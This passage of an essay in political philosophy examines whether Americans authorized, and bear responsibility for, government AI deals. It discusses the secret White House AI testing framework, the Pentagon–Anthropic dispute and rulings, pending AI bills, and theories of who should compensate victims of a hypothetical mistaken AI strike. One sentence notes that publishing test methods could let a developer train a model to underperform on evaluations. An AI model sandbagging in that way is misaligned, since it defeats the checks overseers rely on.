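The White House's framework for testing AI models is a good case for examining Thompson's argument, because the public knows that the framework exists but not what it contains. The June 2026 executive order required officials to design it, and *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 3 that they had met their deadline. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen the contents or when companies would start using it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

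In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) announced that the nonprofit Protect Democracy was suing for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government first handed over 132 pages of records, which revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms on which AI companies take part in a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the legal authority for all of this.

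On October 30 the government refused to release any of the AI framework records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records totaling 60 pages and said they could not release even parts of them. One is a seven-page document from July 31 titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

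A defender of the refusal could say that the public has already authorized this kind of secrecy. Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act openly and wrote exemptions into it, and Protect Democracy can ask a judge to check whether officials have applied them correctly. For the framework, officials cited the exemptions for classified information, for information that another law protects, and for privileged material such as internal deliberations. The exemption for classified information makes sense for some of the contents, because if the government published exactly how it measures a model's hacking ability, a developer could train a model to do badly on the test.

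This defense is weaker for the rest. Knowing who the trusted partners are might help a spy, but it would also let citizens see whether the president's friends were among them. The name of the statute that lets officials run the framework seems even less useful to an enemy. And the exemption for deliberations mainly protects the advice and drafts that come before a decision, but the White House had said the framework was finished. Officials may have good answers, but so far they have asked the public to accept secrecy about why the secrecy is lawful. Thompson's argument rules that out, because people can't debate whether a secret is justified if the justification is secret too.

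### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The terms of one AI deal became national news because the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over them. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's terms for using Claude had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of AI to kill without human control. These limits were contractual promises that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means, and it could not see how the military used its model. While the limits were in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

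In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

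Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. He threatened that the Pentagon would otherwise label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential industries, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred everyone who does business with the military from having any dealings with the company. Anthropic received the formal designation on March 4. That same morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

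Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. Lin blocked the measures before her in March, while the appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the other designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals judges, who set a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of managing military technology from a courtroom during a war. The final rulings also went different ways:

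| | California, August 27 | Washington, D.C., September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
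| Outcome | Anthropic won on most of its claims | The designation stands |

Lin found no sign that the government really feared sabotage, because it kept negotiating with Anthropic and later discussed working together on a newer model. But Anthropic lost its claim, based on Youngstown, that the president had no authority for his order. Lin held that the company had mentioned the procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his powers. She also noted that nobody disputed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

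In Washington, the judges split two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the 2018 law concerns a company's actions, regardless of its motives. It found that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about relying on Claude because each new version would reflect Anthropic's choices in training. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

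On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would rehear the case because it had overturned rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

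### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's best argument is democratic. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". If a company that sold trucks to the army could forbid their use in a particular war, voters would lose some control over their own military. Amodei, unlike a president's party, can't be voted out. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a practical version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the president's agenda. He says a company may decline the government's business, but commanders need to know that a system they depend on will be available for every lawful mission.

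Amodei accepted much of this, saying in his February 26 statement that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. If Anthropic had won the argument, a private company would have set the limits on how an army uses AI. Many poll respondents preferred those limits, but their preference doesn't mean that citizens authorized them.

Still, the government's argument shows only that officials have a better claim to decide than a company does, not that the public approved their decision. If a babysitter and a pizza delivery driver disagree about the children's bedtime, the babysitter should decide, but the parents may have wanted a different time. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, but Hegseth made "any lawful use" the standard with a memorandum.

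He might reply that Congress still has a say, because its laws determine which uses are "lawful". This is persuasive where Congress has considered the matter. But if Amodei is right that the surveillance laws didn't anticipate AI, some uses are lawful only because Congress didn't foresee them. The same rules may apply to an analyst who reads one suspect's purchased location data and an AI agent that reads everybody's, although lawmakers might have written different ones for the agent. In such cases, a contract for all lawful uses lets officials make decisions that Congress has not made.

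Without the public argument over the contract, few Americans would have known that the Pentagon wanted these two restrictions removed. Yet one reason Michael gave for calling Anthropic a risk was that it had become "increasingly hostile" through the press during the negotiations. A government is entitled to be annoyed when a supplier negotiates in public, but if Lin is right that officials punished Anthropic for its criticism, the punishment made other companies less likely to tell the public about terms they object to. If the appeals court is right that Anthropic lost its place only because it refused a term, companies can still speak freely, though they may be reluctant to do so.

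### What Congress has done

Section 3252 requires the defense secretary to notify the relevant congressional committees of designations like this one and explain his reasons. He must also find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Hegseth sent the letters, but Lin found that they did not describe any less intrusive measures Hegseth had considered. An obvious one would have been to stop using Claude without labeling its maker a security threat. So even the committees lacked a material fact, and their silence afterward would be weak evidence that they approved.

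The main AI bills pending in December 2026 would regulate companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

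If Congress passed one of these, Americans would have public rules for testing AI models, approved by their representatives. That would be much closer to specific authorization than a framework only the government and its partners can read. The law would not settle whether the military may use AI agents to select targets or search Americans' data. The annual defense bill would be a more natural place to decide that. In early December, however, the AI question in the news about that bill was whether to tighten export controls on chips, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Those controls limit what American companies sell abroad and do not govern how the Pentagon uses the AI it buys.

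### Publicity without a vote

Publicity can give people the knowledge they need to ratify a deal, but they still have to approve it. A tenant who reads that her landlord plans to turn the courtyard into a parking lot, and says nothing because she thinks he won't listen, hasn't agreed to the plan. Americans who followed the Anthropic dispute were in a similar position. They knew about two possible uses of AI but couldn't vote on either. They could vote in the midterms eight months later, but only for candidates who also had positions on many other issues.

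Publicity still makes some difference to authorization. On Parrish's theory, citizens' responsibility grows with their voice, and people who know about a policy can at least protest against it. Publicity may also influence officials and companies. Days after the dispute became public, OpenAI and the Pentagon added limits on domestic surveillance to their own classified agreement. The timing suggests that public pressure contributed to the change, though this isn't certain. If a government openly keeps a contract for years, and the contract's opponents have real chances to end it but choose not to, their acceptance starts to look like approval.

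The AI deals have not had that kind of test. The most visible argument was over two restrictions in one company's terms. A vote would be a much clearer sign of approval, and it need not reveal any secrets. A member of Congress could propose amending the defense bill to bar the Pentagon from spending money on AI that kills without a human's approval. If both chambers debated the amendment and voted it down, citizens who disliked the result would at least know that their representatives had considered the question and which ones to hold responsible.

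## What weak authorization does to citizens' responsibility

Suppose an AI agent developed under one of the Pentagon's awards mistakes a foreign clinic for a weapons store. The military destroys the clinic, and the United States owes the survivors $300 million. Americans may end up paying even if they authorized the award only weakly, or not at all. A government has no money of its own, so when it pays compensation, the cost ultimately falls on its citizens, as Huseby notes.

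Weak authorization could end citizens' responsibility, reduce it, or leave it unchanged. If authorization was their only connection to the strike, their responsibility disappears. If authorization comes in degrees, their responsibility may shrink, as Parrish thinks it does when citizens have little voice. But they may also be responsible for some other reason, and then the lack of authorization doesn't release them.

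The bill would be $2 each if 150 million taxpayers split it equally. If their responsibility disappears, they owe nothing. If it shrinks by 40%, they owe $1.20 each and the survivors are $120 million short, although the survivors' losses are the same as if American voters had been well informed. If taxpayers' responsibility has another basis, they may owe the full $2, but somebody else may have to pay first.

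### Why blame falls faster than the duty to repair

Collins and Lawford-Smith hold that people are culpable for a wrongful act only if they are its authors and have no excuse. Not knowing that the act would do harm is an excuse, unless a reasonable person would have known. A taxpayer who could not have found out what the agent was for has this excuse, so she is not culpable. If authorship requires control, she is also not an author of the strike, because she had no control over the award.

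The duty to repair a harm is harder to escape because it doesn't require fault, which is why the owner of the dog that snapped its leash should replace her neighbor's plants. Collins and Lawford-Smith point out that someone can also be to blame without having a duty to repair the harm, because they may be unable to. For example, a drunk driver who causes a crash may have no money to pay for the other car.

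Still, the dog's owner has to replace the plants because the dog is hers. Taxpayers also need some connection to the strike to owe repair, and if that connection was authorization, weaker authorization means a weaker duty. Ignorance or powerlessness can remove blame immediately, but the duty to repair lasts as long as some connection does.

Citizens can also become partly to blame again through what they later learn and do. If newspapers reported that the agent kept mistaking clinics for weapons stores, a man who read the reports and then campaigned against testing the agent would deserve some blame for the next mistaken strike.

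Even if many citizens are slightly to blame, their combined fault may be much smaller than the harm. Collins and Lawford-Smith call this a "culpability gap", and someone still has to remedy the harm that citizens' fault doesn't account for.

### Paying because one can

Huseby designed his theory for harms that citizens did not authorize. His procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Those who are morally responsible for the harm should pay first.
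2. If they can't or won't, ask whether the citizens of the state that did the harm can afford to pay.
3. If the citizens can, and others aren't all better able to, they should pay, as long as the prospect of paying gives them a reason to keep their state in check.
4. If it doesn't, look for someone else who can afford it.

The second step draws on the philosopher Simon Caney's work on climate change. If people who can afford to pay refuse, the cost either falls on people who can't or stays with the victims. Huseby admits that his theory makes citizens pay for bad luck, since they may have had no control over the harm, but the victims had bad luck too, and usually worse.

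He also compares the wealth of the two sides, because he doesn't think the poor should have to compensate the rich for a harm they are not to blame for. Most Americans are probably better off than the survivors of the clinic. But if the agent had leaked a billionaire's business plans, the billionaire might have to bear the loss. When the victims are citizens of the state that harmed them, the other citizens should pay. If a federal chatbot wrongly denied people disability benefits, it would be perverse to charge them for part of their own compensation.

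The third step is hard to defend for AI contracts. Someone who expects to pay for a war might think twice about supporting it, but hardly anyone will study defense procurement to avoid losing $2. Citizens also can't restrain uses of AI they don't know about. A defender of the theory could reply that taxpayers who have to pay for hidden failures have a reason to oppose hiding them. Voters also get angrier about wasted public money than their own share of the loss would explain. These motives might be enough when a failure makes the news, but they give people little reason to supervise contracts that almost nobody has heard of.

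Huseby accepts that when the incentive is weak or missing, liability moves to others who can afford it. The obvious candidate is the company that built the agent. Owing $300 million would give the company a much stronger incentive to test its product than owing $2 gives a taxpayer to prevent the harm. The company might then charge the Pentagon more to cover the risk, so taxpayers could still pay part of the bill. But they would pay before the harm, through a price that rises with the danger, which might discourage the Pentagon from buying the riskiest products.

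### Paying because one gained

Another reason to charge the company is that it profited from the award. Some philosophers think that people who benefit from an injustice should help to repair it, even if they did nothing wrong. Citizens might owe something for the same reason, since the Pentagon buys AI agents partly to protect the public.

Jubb (2014), in *Participation in and Responsibility for State Injustices*, rejects this argument. If someone unjustly drives a shop out of business, the shop across the street may gain customers, but this doesn't give its owner a special duty to compensate her rival. A woman who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle should give it back, but her gain doesn't explain this duty, because she would have it even if the thief had overcharged her and she had gained nothing.

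Jubb also argues that nobody can measure what citizens gain from their state. We would have to compare their lives with the lives they would have had without any state, and people who grew up without one would be so different that the comparison makes little sense. This objection is weaker for a single AI contract, because we can compare the United States with how it would have been without the contract to find out what taxpayers gained.

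The larger problem is that people can gain from a contract without gaining from the wrong. Nobody gains from the destruction of a clinic, but taxpayers might gain from the carelessness that caused it, for example if the Pentagon saved $6 million, or 4 cents per taxpayer, by skipping tests. If people owe no more than they gained, taxpayers would owe the survivors $6 million, or 2% of the bill. Benefit is a better reason to charge the company than taxpayers, because the company's gain is larger and easier to trace.

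### Paying because one took part

Jubb thinks authorization is the wrong idea. A defendant who cannot choose who represents her in court has not authorized her lawyer. He also rejects Stilz's comparison of the state to a guardian, because a child needs someone to hold her property in trust only while she is too young to authorize anyone to use it.

He thinks that citizens share responsibility for their state's wrongs because they take part in them. To take part in a project, a person must adjust what she does to its goals and rules and act to further it, rather than merely being used by it. His examples involve a laboratory that makes biological and chemical weapons. George, a chemist who hates its work, takes a job there because a more enthusiastic chemist would otherwise get it. He takes part, even if he tells his bosses every day that he disapproves. Georgina studies how diseases spread,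 and her research happens to help the laboratory more than George's work does. She takes no part because she isn't working to the laboratory's plans. Geoff, a prisoner on whom the laboratory tests its diseases, takes no part either, because it merely uses him.

Jubb argues that citizens are like George when their state relies on their accepting its right to rule, even if the state isn't a democracy. In his view, ordinary Germans shared responsibility for Nazi crimes because the regime depended on broad public acceptance, while North Koreans aren't responsible for what their state does because it controls them by force. So Americans can't avoid responsibility for an AI deal just by showing that they had little democratic say in it.

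Citizens can avoid responsibility for what their state does if it acted behind their backs. In the 1980s Shirley Porter, the Conservative leader of Westminster City Council in London, sold council homes in closely contested wards to move in people likely to vote for her party. The council moved the tenants it evicted into unsafe housing or out of the borough, and denied some of them housing altogether. Porter ran the scheme through a secret administrative structure that bypassed most councillors. Jubb argues that on Stilz's theory, British citizens in general would be responsible for the scheme, because Britain was a democracy and housing was part of the state's job. He thinks this is wrong, because Porter relied on the public's acceptance of the council only as a burglar relies on people going out to work. But he does hold British citizens responsible for the general shape of housing policy,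 which gave her the opportunity.

On this theory, Americans take part in GSA's agreement with OpenAI, because the agency announced it and runs it openly. The defense awards are harder to judge, since the Pentagon announced them without naming the missions. If the Pentagon keeps its uses of AI secret from enemies but tells the defense committees enough to let them stop those uses, the awards look like an ordinary part of national defense, and citizens take part in them. If officials hid the targeting work from the committees because the committees would have objected, they used the public as Porter did when she hid her scheme from the people who were supposed to supervise her. Senator Warren's complaint that the Pentagon had not given Congress meaningful details is worrying, but it doesn't prove that officials hid anything to avoid objections.

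When the public is not held responsible for a wrong done in secret, the victims can be left with nothing. British courts made Porter and her associates personally liable for the council's losses of more than £40 million, but Jubb notes that the people the scheme hurt most directly received no compensation.

### States that launder responsibility

Stilz and Parrish both worry that victims will go uncompensated, which is why Stilz warns of "responsibility-laundering machines". She also thinks citizens would have less reason to watch what their state does if they could disown its acts.

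Steinhoff replies that victims need compensation from someone, but not necessarily from citizens, and that some harms may not call for compensation at all. He has a point, since an insurance company that can't find the driver who hit its customer's car shouldn't bill an uninvolved pedestrian. But when a state does the harm, there may be nobody else who can be made to pay. Officials are rarely rich enough to compensate a war's victims, and a company may be bankrupt or have done nothing wrong.

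If citizens don't have to answer for deals they could not see, a government can relieve them of responsibility by telling them less. Citizens might even come to prefer not knowing, because knowing would oblige them to do something about the deals. The government would then face fewer questions, and the people it harmed would have fewer places to turn for help.

Distinguishing blame from repair solves part of this problem. Citizens who could not have known about a use of AI deserve no blame for it, but the officials who hid it deserve more, because they took away everyone else's chance to object. If citizens remain liable for repairing the harm, compensation is still owed even when the use was secret. This solution doesn't work on Jubb's theory, which also removes citizens' special duty to repair secret wrongs, so it needs something like Huseby's theory or general authorization. It also does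 little to deter officials, since the compensation still comes from public money.

### Whether the public should have been watching

Parrish's theory suggests another reason not to excuse citizens too easily. If the state is its citizens' agent, an inattentive public looks like a principal who has failed to supervise it. A landlord who never checks on her letting agent bears some responsibility when a broken boiler leaves a tenant without heating all winter, because she could have called to check.

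The comparison overstates the public's power to supervise. The landlord has one agent and perhaps three apartments, while the federal government signs far more contracts than anyone could read. A citizen who read the AI contracts would still miss those for bridges and vaccines. People sensibly leave most of this work to auditors, congressional committees and reporters. Not knowing about a particular contract is therefore poor evidence that a citizen neglected her part in supervising the government.

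Only the government and the companies had access to some of the deals' terms, such as the missions of the Pentagon's AI agents. Citizens also did not neglect their duty to supervise the government on those terms, because they could not see them.

The argument from supervision is strongest when a deal's problems are visible and widely reported. If GSA had announced that its chatbot would make final decisions on disability claims, and newspapers had spent a year describing its mistakes, people who ignored the reports would have a poor excuse. For the undisclosed military uses of AI, officials and members of Congress who had the power to demand answers are mainly responsible for the failure of supervision.

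### Three citizens and one bill

Ruth, Dana and Carol live in the United States and pay taxes. Ruth supports the defense awards and has written to her newspaper to praise them. Dana opposes them and speaks against them at public meetings. Carol has never heard of them. Then the agent misidentifies the clinic, and the $300 million bill arrives.

| Reason for sharing the cost | Ruth (supports) | Dana (opposes) | Carol (has never heard) |
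|---|---|---|---|
| General authorization, Stilz | Owes a share | Owes a share | Owes a share |
| General authorization, Parrish | Owes more than Dana | Owes less than Ruth | Owes a share, but its size is unclear |
| Ability and incentives, Huseby | Pays before the others if her support was wrong | Pays if those at fault don't and the incentive works | Same as Dana |
| Participation, Jubb | Owes a share unless officials hid the use from those who should have supervised it | Same as Ruth | Same as Ruth |
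| Benefit | Owes at most what she gained from the wrong | Same rule | Same rule |

Ruth may owe less than she first seems to. Huseby wants people who endorsed a wrongful act to pay before those who didn't. But Americans who supported the Iraq war supported the war itself, while Ruth supported giving the army better software, not destroying a clinic. She would be morally responsible if she had knowingly cheered for letting the agent choose targets without a human check. Jubb goes further and denies that wanting a wrong to happen gives someone a special duty to repair it.

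Dana has the strongest complaint, because she is responsible under most of these theories despite her efforts. Stilz expects dissenters to share the cost, and on Jubb's theory Dana resembles George, who keeps objecting and keeps going to work. Pasternak might excuse her if she felt that her citizenship itself was forced on her. But in *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?* (2021), a post on the London School of Economics blog EUROPP, Pasternak cites surveys in which most citizens of democracies call their membership an important part of who they are. Dana probably speaks at meetings because she feels the same way. Jubb doubts that resentment should matter anyway, since people can intentionally take part in things they resent.

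Huseby's own reasoning gives Dana a better argument. If the purpose of charging citizens is to make them restrain their state, a discount for those who tried to restrain it would strengthen the incentive. Charging Dana and Carol the same amount gives neither of them a personal reason to go to meetings. But people could earn the discount with little effort, by posting an objection to every contract the government signs.

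Carol deserves no blame for a use of AI that the Pentagon never disclosed. If the agent's mistakes had been front-page news for years, Beerbohm might consider her an accessory. But on Stilz's theory, her innocence does not reduce her share of the repairs, and on Huseby's, it only means that responsibility for the repairs falls first on those at fault.

In practice, the government could not bill the three women differently based on their opinions. Ballots are secret, and Huseby agrees with Pasternak that sorting supporters from opponents would be impractical and could set citizens against one another. The money would therefore come from general taxation. If Dana is a surgeon and Ruth is a cashier, Dana will probably pay more than Ruth toward the award, even though Dana opposed it.
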